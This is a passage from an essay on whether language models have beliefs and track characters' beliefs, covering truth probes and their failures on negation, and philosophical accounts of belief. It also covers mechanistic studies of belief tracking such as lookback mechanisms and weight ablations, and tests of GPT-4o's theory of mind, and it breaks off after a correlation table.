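**Coherence** requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent with one another. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The decoding method should also work on combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". Without some coherence, there would be no fact about what the model takes the world to be like. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the decoded probabilities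 of "even" and "odd" should add up to one.

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that marked truth for statements about numbers but not about cities would fail. This matters in practice because researchers want to decode beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. They can test for uniformity by training a probe on some subjects and trying it on others.

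What counts as uniform may change as tools improve. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that probes for complex statements did better at later layers. A method that predicted the right layer for each kind of statement could count as uniform even if no single layer worked for every kind.

**Use** requires the representation to play the role of a belief in producing the model's output. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If an experimenter shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should stop recommending the umbrella and perhaps suggest the newspaper.

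Testing whether a model uses a decodable variable is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect on the output depends on what else is driving the output. True beliefs would help both a model trying to tell the truth and a model trying to deceive, but the two would write different things. Yetman finds use too vague a standard, and would require the state to be part of the mechanism behind some robust behaviour.

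Herrmann and Levinstein think a separate condition for misrepresentation would be redundant, because any mechanism that tags sentences as true can mistakenly tag a false one.

### Truth and the word "not"

Each standard is easy to meet for the wrong reasons if researchers optimise for it alone. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes for accuracy on 6,084 statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes did well when tested on subjects left out of their training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Almost none of the original statements contained a negation, so they also tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

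The table gives percentage accuracy on scientific facts. For the last column, the training data also included the original, positive facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

| Layer | Positive facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

Before the extra training, the probes scored below 50% on the negated statements, which is worse than guessing, since about half of those statements were true. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, and would score about 18%. The scores suggest that the probes responded to negation, but not nearly enough. They had learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

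The failure on negations shows that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had not found a representation of truth, but the model might have had one elsewhere, since they probed only the last few layers. Bürger and colleagues' classifier for true and false sentences used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that truth was easiest to separate in the early to middle layers and harder in later ones. Bürger and colleagues also fitted one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence was negated. Better probing therefore seems able to solve the problem with negations, at least in some models.

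A deeper problem is that negation was only one of many properties that could stand in for truth. A probe would do just as well on the original data if it had learned any of these:

- the sentence is true and commonly believed;
- the sentence is true and in the style of Wikipedia;
- the scientific community accepts the sentence.

Researchers can write new sentences to rule out some of these, but not all of them, because they need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and such statements are usually commonly believed as well. Mistakes in the labels add to the problem. One of the original facts was that humans have five senses, which textbooks used to repeat but which is not clearly true. On a sentence like that, a probe for what textbooks assert could match the label better than a probe for truth.

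Could coherence do the job instead, since it doesn't need labels? Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs consisting of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trains a probe *p* to minimise the average of

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term penalises a probe if its probabilities for the two statements don't add up to one. The second stops it from giving both a probability of 0.5. Neither term uses information about which statement is true, yet Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets.

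However, a probe can reduce both terms to zero by giving every positive sentence a probability of 1 and every negated sentence a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting the activations so that positive and negated sentences had the same average and spread. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to plain factual sentences, the adjustment didn't prevent it. In the last layer, their probe gave positive sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. The probe's outputs were very coherent, but it was detecting the word "not", and its accuracy was 55%.

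A better adjustment might fix that, but coherence still wouldn't be sufficient, because many properties besides truth obey the laws of probability. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed add up to one.

A probe can find a direction that the model uses and still do badly on coherence. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied how earlier sentences in a text affect probes for truth. Context that should have made no difference often changed the probes' outputs. But the experiments also suggested that models use the directions the probes found when they infer a conclusion from a premise.

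Levinstein and Herrmann use the example of an uncle who gives stock tips to explain why it matters how a model uses information. The uncle is reliably wrong, so his nephew forecasts accurately by reversing whatever he says. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys stocks based on his own predictions. A probe is like the nephew because it is trained to forecast accurately, regardless of what the model does with the information.

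### Testing all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to language models. They trained linear probes, with controls, on single attention heads and on the vector that each layer passes to the next.

Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of use. They measured coherence by checking the probes' probabilities and testing the probes on datasets they hadn't been trained on, and found it moderate across models. For uniformity, they found that training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

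They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its role, meaning its causes and effects. A minimal version requires only a modest part of the role beliefs play in people. Someone who thinks belief also requires consciousness, or a body, could accept all the results and reject the conclusion.

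This is the most direct evidence so far that models can meet the standards together, but two of the findings need careful interpretation. Training a probe on many subjects favours a direction that works for all of them, so the best evidence of uniformity comes from subjects left out of training. A change in behaviour alone is also weaker than the change Herrmann and Levinstein describe, in which the model's advice gets worse in exactly the way a false belief about umbrellas would make it worse.

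The same representation must also meet both standards. If one direction tracked the truth while another drove the model's answers, neither would meet both. Evidence from multimodal models supports this concern. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), the best layer for probing ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, depending on the model, while the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way through in all three architectures. One suggested explanation is that steering needs a layer where the information is already clear but enough layers remain to act on the change.

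### From the model's beliefs to Tom's

Neither Harding nor Herrmann and Levinstein apply their conditions to what a character believes, so the extension here goes beyond their claims. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) provides some precedent by applying the four standards to representations of emotion, though it finds that they fit unevenly. Emotions are neither true nor false and don't entail one another, so it's unclear what coherence would require. A character's beliefs should be an easier case, since they can be true or false and have logical consequences.

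Accuracy has to change the most. Tom is wrong about the facts, so a variable for his belief should match what he could conclude from what he saw and what people told him. Fidelity to a character's evidence is only a first approximation, though. Othello could have known that Desdemona was faithful, but he believed Iago. A good variable would follow what Othello concluded, even though his evidence allowed a better conclusion. Tests should therefore start with stories in which characters draw the obvious conclusion, for the same reason that tests of a model's own beliefs start with settled facts.

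A variable that represents belief has to be coherent for each character. If it represents Tom as thinking the keys are in the bowl, it should also represent him as not thinking they are in the drawer. Different characters' beliefs may conflict, and in a false-belief story they have to. Suppose a probe assigns probabilities of 0.9 to the bowl and 0.1 to the drawer for Tom, and 0.05 to the bowl and 0.95 to the drawer for Mia. Each character's probabilities add up to one, but so do the averages over both characters, 0.475 for the bowl and 0.525 for the drawer, which match neither character's beliefs. So besides checking the totals, the experimenter has to show that the variable belongs to a particular character, for example by asking about Tom and Mia in the same story.

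Rephrasing is also trickier, because a character may not know that two names refer to the same person. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, though they are the same man. If a model has learned the story, its own beliefs should be the same under either name, while its variable for Lois's beliefs should differ between them. This makes a useful test, because a variable that tracked facts about the world would have the same value for both names. More ordinary changes of wording should make no difference, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Bortoletto and colleagues' probes for a character's belief became less accurate when they added irrelevant text to the prompt.

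Stability over time also matters more for a character's beliefs than for the model's own. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require a model's beliefs to be stable, partly because they think it is too early to say what stability should involve. But false-belief stories depend on it, since Tom's belief should stay the same while Mia moves the keys and change when he opens the drawer. An experimenter could track the variable after each sentence to see whether it changes at the right moments.

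Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for Tom and Noor, for keys and milk, and whether someone was out of the room or heard old gossip. This resembles Davies's demand for a single inner mechanism, but it's weaker because it concerns how we can read the variable rather than how the model computes it. Several mechanisms could write their results along the same direction, one for moved objects and another for gossip, and a single probe would then read them all.

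If the model uses Tom's variable, shifting it should change the model's predictions about Tom but not about Mia. The effect of the shift should also depend on what Tom wants. Suppose whoever finds the keys has to drive to the airport at five in the morning, and Tom would rather not. If the model represents him as thinking the keys are in the bowl, it should predict that he stays away from the bowl. A variable that only made the word "bowl" more likely would fail this test. By this standard, a probe's accuracy can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues could decode Noor's label from their best heads, but pushing along the probe's direction hardly affected the model's answers about her.

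A model could also be right about Tom's beliefs without having a special variable for them. "Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl" is a true sentence about the story. If the model has a general mechanism for tagging sentences as true, it might tag this one like any other fact about Tom, such as that he went running. Its knowledge of Tom's mind would then be part of its own beliefs about the story. Probing for truth in sentences containing "Tom thinks" can't distinguish this arrangement from one in which the model keeps a separate record of what Tom believes.

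### Belief without an inner variable

All of these standards assume that finding a belief means finding an inner state that functions as one. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general procedure. Researchers choose functions typical of belief, look for a state that performs them, and conclude that the model has beliefs if they find one. But many philosophers think that belief doesn't require such a state.

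On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, set out in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), believing something means having most of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go there when she wants a beer, say yes if a guest asks, and feel surprised if she finds none. We can't infer from this how her brain stores the information. If she has only some of these dispositions, there may be no simple answer to whether she believes it.

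Schwitzgebel's account fits implicit beliefs particularly well. Nearly everyone believes that no giraffe has ever been prime minister of Canada, but few people have considered the matter, and it would be odd if their brains had already stored the belief. Philosophers who hold that beliefs require inner representations usually reply that people can quickly derive such beliefs from stored ones. Schwitzgebel needs no separate explanation, because on his account the belief consists mostly of being ready to agree with the claim and to be astonished by evidence against it. Implicit beliefs of this kind differ from tacit knowledge of grammar because people can reason with them as soon as the subject comes up.

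Daniel Dennett's view, often called interpretationism, is that a system has a belief if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having that belief. In Dennett's example, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no statement that the queen should come out early. The tendency emerged from many computations about other things.

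Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, considers it productive to attribute beliefs to language models whose behaviour is coherent enough. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded attributes, then compared each model's report of which attribute had mattered most with the pattern of its choices. The models chose as if they had stable priorities, but they could only partly report them. Researchers can establish a pattern like this without examining a model's internals.

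Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't need inner representations. Decision theorists, for example, have long derived a person's beliefs from her preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models for the practical reason that we can observe a lot of people's behaviour but have little access to their brains, whereas a language model gives us text and complete access to its activations. This contrast has weakened since they wrote, because models that carry out long tasks with software tools provide much more behaviour to interpret.

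A common objection to relying on behaviour is that very different systems could share all their dispositions. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It would seem to have many beliefs, but most people's intuition is that it has none. Behaviour can still rule out the crudest tables. Yetman describes a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When they withheld a quarter of the possible games from training, 99.98% of its moves were still legal in a test on all kinds of games, a result that a table of memorised games could not have produced.

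In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for inner representation. They hold that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, so finding a representation would not settle whether a model has beliefs. They find some encouraging behavioural evidence of such dispositions, particularly from games of strategy, but conclude that the data are inconclusive.

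An interpretationist could say that a model believes Tom will look in the bowl, and even that it understands false belief, if it gives enough good answers. That may be a good use of the words, but it leaves the question about tacit knowledge open. The chess program, for example, might bring its queen out early because it awards points for every square its pieces can reach, or because the programmer stored a long list of openings that happen to involve the queen. An opponent could predict either program's play by assuming that it likes to get its queen out early, but she would have to look at the code to find out which one she was playing.

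## How a model computes what a character believes

A language model's weights don't show what it does at each step the way a chess program's code does, so researchers guess at an algorithm and test whether the model's activations behave like the algorithm's variables. Their main tool is the interchange intervention. An experimenter runs the model on two texts, an original and a counterfactual. She copies one activation from the counterfactual run into the same place in the original run, continues the original run, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

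Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain activation represents where Tom believes his keys are. She copies that activation from the model's run on a second story, in which Tom left his keys on a shelf, into its run on the first. If she is right, the model should now answer "shelf", although the first story doesn't mention a shelf.

She repeats this for many pairs of texts and makes the same replacement in the algorithm each time. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy:

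accuracy = (pairs on which the altered model and the altered algorithm give the same answer) / (all pairs).

She can also copy only part of an activation. If *h*ₒ comes from the original run and *h*꜀ from the counterfactual one, the new activation is

*h* = *P h*꜀ + (*I* − *P*) *h*ₒ,

where *P* keeps only the component in a few chosen directions and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. The copied values are ones the model computed itself, which makes them a better guide to its normal processing than a push along a probe's direction, although the mixture of two runs may still be a state it would never reach on its own.

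### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used interchange interventions to work out how models answer questions about stories like this one. Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

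The researchers wrote their own stories because in BigToM, the source of Noor's story, changing one detail often makes the rest of the story incoherent. They built their dataset, CausalToM, by filling four templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 contents. Of the 15 models they tried, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered more than 80% of questions correctly both with and without a statement about who can see whom. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories for which the model had answered the questions correctly.

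The algorithm they propose has five steps:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels "second character" and "second container" together with the label "second drink". At "beer", it stores the three "first" labels.
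3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token.
4. Attention heads at the last token find the drink whose stored labels match and fetch its label, "second drink".
5. Later heads use this label to find the same drink again, and this time fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call step 4 the binding lookback and step 5 the answer lookback. Both use attention. The last token has a query vector *q*, each earlier token has a key vector *k*, and the last token's attention to an earlier token is proportional to exp(*q* · *k* / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the vectors. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of one label. One copy (the address) sits beside the information to be fetched, and the other (the pointer) goes to the token where that information will be used. When the two match, *q* · *k* is large and attention brings the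 information to that token. This suits a model that reads the story before the question, because it can store every drink under its labels and fetch the right one after reading the question.

### What happens when the labels change

In one test, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. They kept the question about Carla's cup the same. They then copied the activation at the last token from the run on this story into the run on the original story, one layer at a time, for each of the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

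After layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs, so by then the activation holds the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The algorithm predicts this. Tea is the first drink in the counterfactual story, so at these layers the last token holds only the label "first drink", which refers to beer in the original story.

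A second test targeted the stored labels. The counterfactual story reverses the order of the two original sentences, so each drink keeps its owner and container but has different labels. The researchers copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from this story into the same words in the original. The words and their owners were the same in both runs, but the answer changed to "beer", most reliably between layers 33 and 38. The beer now carried the "second" labels that matched the question.

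If the address and the pointer are copies of one label, changing the label before the model copies it should not change the answer, because the copies will still match. Prakash and colleagues changed the labels at the characters' names and containers, and the answer stayed the same. When they also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the answer became "beer". This effect appeared between layers 20 and 34, and it is good evidence that there are two copies.

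The labels occupy only a few of the dimensions in the model's activations. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues reported that for the answer lookback they needed to change only 9 directions in one case and 30 in another, out of 8,192 dimensions.

For this narrow set of stories, the results come close to what Davies required. The same few directions work for different names, containers and drinks. The labels also provide the shared property that he thought distributed networks lacked, because "Bob" in one story and "Carla" in another share the label "first character", however else their activations differ. So there is probably a causal common factor, but it is much less clear that it is a common factor for *beliefs*.

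### Who put what where

Each container in these stories is filled only once, so no character has a false belief about its contents. A character either knows what is in it or has no idea. The question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" therefore has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" A mechanism that records who did what to which object would answer every question whose answer is a drink, and it would work just as well for questions about who owns which bicycle.

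The remaining questions are like "What does Bob believe the cup contains?", where Bob hasn't seen Carla fill it and the answer should be "unknown". No single drink matches both Bob's label and the cup's label. Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode for their algorithm has no rule for this case, although it is the one in which a character's belief differs from the facts.

Every prompt begins with a list of rules, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. The prompt therefore states a principle of the theory, and a model that follows this principle may be using the stated rule rather than tacit knowledge of it. Repeating the experiments without the rules would be one way to check.

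### When Bob can see Carla

Belief matters more in the second version of the stories, which adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. The right answer to the question about Bob and the cup is now "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which the model creates a "visibility ID" at the sentence about who can see whom and later uses it to fetch information about the character being watched.

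They tested this with pairs of stories that differ in whether the character can see the other. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence from the story in which the character can see changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Copying both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards, including between those two ranges, where neither worked alone. The researchers conclude that the lookback happens in this gap, where changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

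A gap like this could have a simpler cause. If information from the visibility sentence reaches the question over several layers, copying activations halfway through would change only part of that information, perhaps too little to change the answer.

It is also uncertain what information the model fetches. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it is the label of the watched character, which would give Bob access to whatever Carla did. Their interventions became less successful when they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, which fits this suggestion. But they acknowledge that they can't settle the question with two-character stories. The cup contains coffee, and the only alternative answer is "unknown", so a signal that only prompted the model to say what is in the cup would have the same effect.

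Stories with three characters could distinguish between these possibilities, because Bob might see Carla but not Dan. All three models could handle three characters when nobody saw anyone else, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same two lookbacks in those stories. None of the models answered reliably once the story said who could see whom. The evidence is therefore weakest for the part of the algorithm that is most about belief, and the behaviour that part is meant to explain is unreliable with three characters.

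Even in the two-character stories, a sentence states explicitly who can see whom. In Tom's story, the model would have to infer that a man who has gone running can't see his hallway.

### The same steps in different directions

As a preliminary check on other stories, Prakash and colleagues ran some of the experiments with Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs. In one test, the original was the version of Noor's story in which the right answer is almond milk, and the counterfactual was an unrelated story whose right answer was "thrilling plot". Copying the last token's activation from the counterfactual into the original between layers 33 and 51 changed the answer about Noor to oat milk.

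They interpret this as the effect of a "first state" label, since the thrilling plot was the first state mentioned in its story and oat milk was the first in Noor's. But BigToM stories mention the old state first, and the old state is the right answer only if the character missed the change. The copied activation could therefore have carried the information that the character missed a change. That would also have changed the answer from almond milk to oat milk, and it would be more interesting for theory of mind. CausalToM avoids this problem because its sentence order is unrelated to what anyone knows.

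The two datasets involved similar layers, but the directions that carried the pointer at the last token in BigToM differed substantially from those in CausalToM. This matters because Davies's criterion requires a single mechanism, not several that work alike. If changing the mechanism for CausalToM's restaurant stories left the answers to BigToM stories unchanged, the model would resemble the speaker who keeps a separate copy of the same information for each sentence about John. Prakash and colleagues leave the discrepancy for future work, but it may be the paper's most important result for the attribution of tacit knowledge.

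### A few weights that affect many things

A different way to look for a mechanism is to damage the model's weights and see which abilities suffer. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, did this with 15 models. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* later published the study under another title. They first estimated how sensitive each weight was by measuring how steeply the model's loss on false-belief stories and their controls changed with that weight. The estimate for weight *i* is

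*H*ᵢᵢ ≈ average of *g*ᵢ²,

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss on one story. They selected the most sensitive weights in each matrix, left out any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text, and set the rest to the average of the other weights in the matrix.

The researchers tried changing up to 0.005% of the weights in each matrix and reported the share that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, which makes the effects look somewhat larger than they would in a fresh test. For Llama-3-8B, that share was 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 of 8 billion weights. Changing randomly chosen weights had no such effect.

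The table shows percentage scores before and after the damage for five of the models. Two of the eight tasks involve false beliefs, one about a mislabelled container and the other about a moved object. The other six are controls in which the character knows the truth, for example because the container is open. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | False belief, contents | False belief, moved object | All eight tasks | Perplexity |
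|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 → 32.0 | 48.0 → 20.0 | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96.0 | 68.0 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 51.7 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 → 25.0 | 42.5 → 12.5 | 66.9 → 43.4 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 10.5 → 13.0 | 38.3 → 38.1 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74.0 → 73.0 | 60.5 → 62.5 | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

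The models other than Jamba lost an average of 8.7 points on the false-belief tasks and 12.7 points on the controls, about a fifth of their original score in both cases. If the damaged weights were specifically for working out what mistaken people think, scores on the false-belief tasks should have fallen more than scores on the controls.

The damaged models were also worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most of them scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

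Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position embedding, which most current language models use to encode word order. It rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The sensitive weights were concentrated in the matrices that produce queries and keys, and at the rotation frequencies where the activations were largest. Many attention heads direct spare attention to the first token of a text, and damaging these weights also disrupted that pattern. In the tenth layer of one model, more than 30% of these "attention sinks" moved elsewhere.

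Jamba doesn't use rotary embedding, and its average score rose slightly. That fits the explanation, but Jamba is only one model, and its architecture differs from the others' in other ways too.

These results suggest damage to a system for finding things in a text. Such damage would disrupt copying, and it could plausibly disrupt the lookbacks, which also depend on matching queries with keys, although nobody has tested this. The system could be a common cause of the model's answers about belief without containing a theory of belief, just as a speaker's ears are a common cause of all her judgements about meaning but contain no theory of meaning.

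### Reading beliefs from early layers

*CoSToM* locates mental states in much earlier layers than Prakash and colleagues do. It uses a second copy of a model to answer questions about the first copy's activations. In one of its two datasets, two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy identified the first negotiator's beliefs correctly 25.0% of the time from layer 2 activations, but only 8.9% of the time from layer 24 activations. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 28.1% and 5.8%. The paper concludes that models encode beliefs, desires and intentions mainly in their early layers.

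These results probably reveal more about the second copy, which can work out the beliefs itself from early activations that are still close to the words of the dialogue. Later activations may be in a form it can't use as input. In a set of dialogues about persuasion, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one speaker's beliefs was already 58.1% at layer 0, where the model has had almost no chance to compute anything about the speakers' minds.

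*CoSToM* calls its procedure causal tracing, but unlike Meng and colleagues' tracing of facts about the Eiffel Tower, it doesn't test which activations the model's own predictions depend on.

The study then trains small additions to the early layers so that the second copy answers questions about mental states correctly, and reports that the model negotiates and persuades better as a result. Because this improvement comes from training on labelled beliefs, it is weak evidence about how the original model tracked beliefs.

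### Beliefs and photographs

A more direct way to test whether a mechanism is specific to beliefs is to compare beliefs with photographs, which can also be out of date but don't involve a mind. Sahin made this comparison in an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the three models whose lookbacks Prakash and colleagues studied. Some prompts were about a person's belief and others about a photograph, and either could differ from the current state of the world.

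Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracked whether the initial belief or photograph still matched the world. Intervening on these heads affected the answer in both kinds of story. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting that a representation no longer fits reality.

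If this holds up in other models, it counts against both the idea that the model has a mechanism specifically for minds and the idea that it has only memorised the form of false-belief stories. But shared heads in the middle of the network don't show that all the earlier processing is shared. The model has to use the fact that Tom was out running to infer that he missed the move, and the fact that a photograph was taken earlier to infer that it doesn't show the move. Two separate mechanisms could make these inferences and pass the results to the same heads.

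*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* describes a similar division of work in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. It compares questions about what a character believes with questions about what is true. The researchers took the part of the activations that held the believed value, such as "blue", and inserted it while the model was answering a question about reality. The model's answer moved between 87% and 95% of the way to the inserted value, so the model seems to represent "blue" in the same form whether it is a fact or a character's belief. A separate "router" selects whether the model answers with the believed value or the real one, and its effects hardly carried over from one kind of question to the other.

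The router is therefore the better place to look for something specific to belief. But a model also has to distinguish questions about what a photograph shows from questions about what is there now, and it might use the same router for that.

Some of the relevant mechanisms may also be involved in pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. *On Emergent Social World Models*, the source of Tom's story, looks for the units in language models that matter for theory of mind, and argues that they work together with pragmatic reasoning rather than in isolation. A person who reasons about minds would use that ability to interpret speakers, so this overlap is easier to reconcile with a theory of mind than an overlap with photographs.

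### Telling the two apart

A comparison of beliefs, records and plain actions within the same restaurant story is still missing. Researchers could ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains, what her order slip lists as the cup's contents, and what she poured into it. They could then copy the pointer from one kind of question to another to see whether the model uses the same lookbacks for all three. It probably does, but that wouldn't be evidence against its having a theory of mind, because anyone who applies such a theory also has to remember who did what.

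The step that determines whether a belief gets updated is more informative. Bob might learn about the coffee by watching Carla, hearing about it from Dan or reading the label on the cup. His order slip might change because the kitchen reprints it. An experimenter could identify the component that registers the update when Bob watches, disable it, and then test all the other cases. The prompt should not state any rules about belief, and Bob should be wrong in some of the stories.

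If the model then failed in every case where Bob learns something but still answered correctly about the slip, the component would be a good candidate for a causal common factor for beliefs. If the model also failed on the slip, the common factor would belong to a more general pattern, in which both people and records keep their old content until something changes it. If the model failed only when Bob watches, it would have a mechanism for sentences about seeing and would need others for everything else that can change what a person believes.

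## What makes mental-state tracking a theory

A mechanism that updated a character's beliefs whenever he learned something would be only part of a theory of mind. Where Tom goes depends on what he wants as well as on where he thinks his keys are. To predict what he does, a model has to combine the two, and do so in the same way for other people, objects and wishes. A theory of mind therefore needs general principles about how perception produces beliefs and how beliefs and desires together produce actions.

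Language models seem to have more trouble predicting actions than tracking beliefs. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track beliefs in social stories but struggled to work out what the characters would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the link between models' representations of belief and their planning as brittle.

### The theory-theory

The psychologists Alison Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Henry Wellman argued for the theory-theory, the view that people's everyday understanding of minds is a theory, much like a scientific one. People posit beliefs and desires, which nobody can see, to explain what they can see, just as scientists posit genes or electrons. The same principles let people predict an action from someone's beliefs and desires, and infer beliefs and desires from an action.

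On this view, children also replace one theory with another as evidence accumulates. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that suggest such a change. In one, an adult showed disgust at crackers and delight at raw broccoli. Young children who preferred crackers still gave her the broccoli, so they understood that her desires differed from theirs. In the other, experimenters showed three-year-olds that a candy box contained a pencil. The children then predicted that a friend who hadn't looked inside would expect a pencil. They seem to have a theory that includes desires but not false beliefs.

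The main alternative to the theory-theory is simulation. Hu and colleagues mention a third possibility, that people sometimes judge someone's mind directly from visible features of behaviour.

This disagreement makes it hard to say what computation a model would have to share with people. Hu and colleagues think the difference between sharing people's computation and merely matching their answers explains why the evidence on language models looks mixed. Most of the favourable studies compare answers, while most of the unfavourable ones alter the tasks to test whether the model's method resembles a person's, so both groups could be right.

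A model could have a theory of mind that differs from the human one. Testing for that requires a way to recognise a theory without comparing it to the human one.

### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, propose three such tests. A theory should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically; abstract, so that it applies to situations that look different; and consistent, so that its predictions of actions agree with its explanations of them. The researchers ran the tests in November 2024 on the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released that May.

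To test coherence, the researchers invented a setting called ContainerWorld. Jason stands in a room next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason has a belief about what each one holds. He likes apples, oranges or both. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires give 243 versions of the question "Which container would Jason open?" The researchers asked GPT-4o all of them and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

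They compared these with the predictions of HumanToM, a set of rules according to which Jason does whatever he expects to be best after allowing for the walk. They also tried simpler versions that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. GPT-4o's answers matched the full set of rules most closely.

This is a fairly easy test. Jason can't see into the containers, so their real contents should make no difference, which leaves only 27 combinations of belief and desire. The walk is worthwhile only if Jason thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he does, which is true in four of the 27. A rule that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o agreed more with HumanToM than with that rule, so it got at least some of the harder cases right. HumanToM is itself a model of how people reason, and the study reports no answers from actual people.

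To test abstraction, the researchers replaced the fruit with films. In MovieWorld, a visitor to a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket, so every question in one setting has a counterpart in the other.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer the beliefs or desires behind an action. The table shows how well its answers in ContainerWorld predicted its answers in MovieWorld. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

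| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| Belief | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| Desire | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Belief and desire together | .39 | .20 to .57 |

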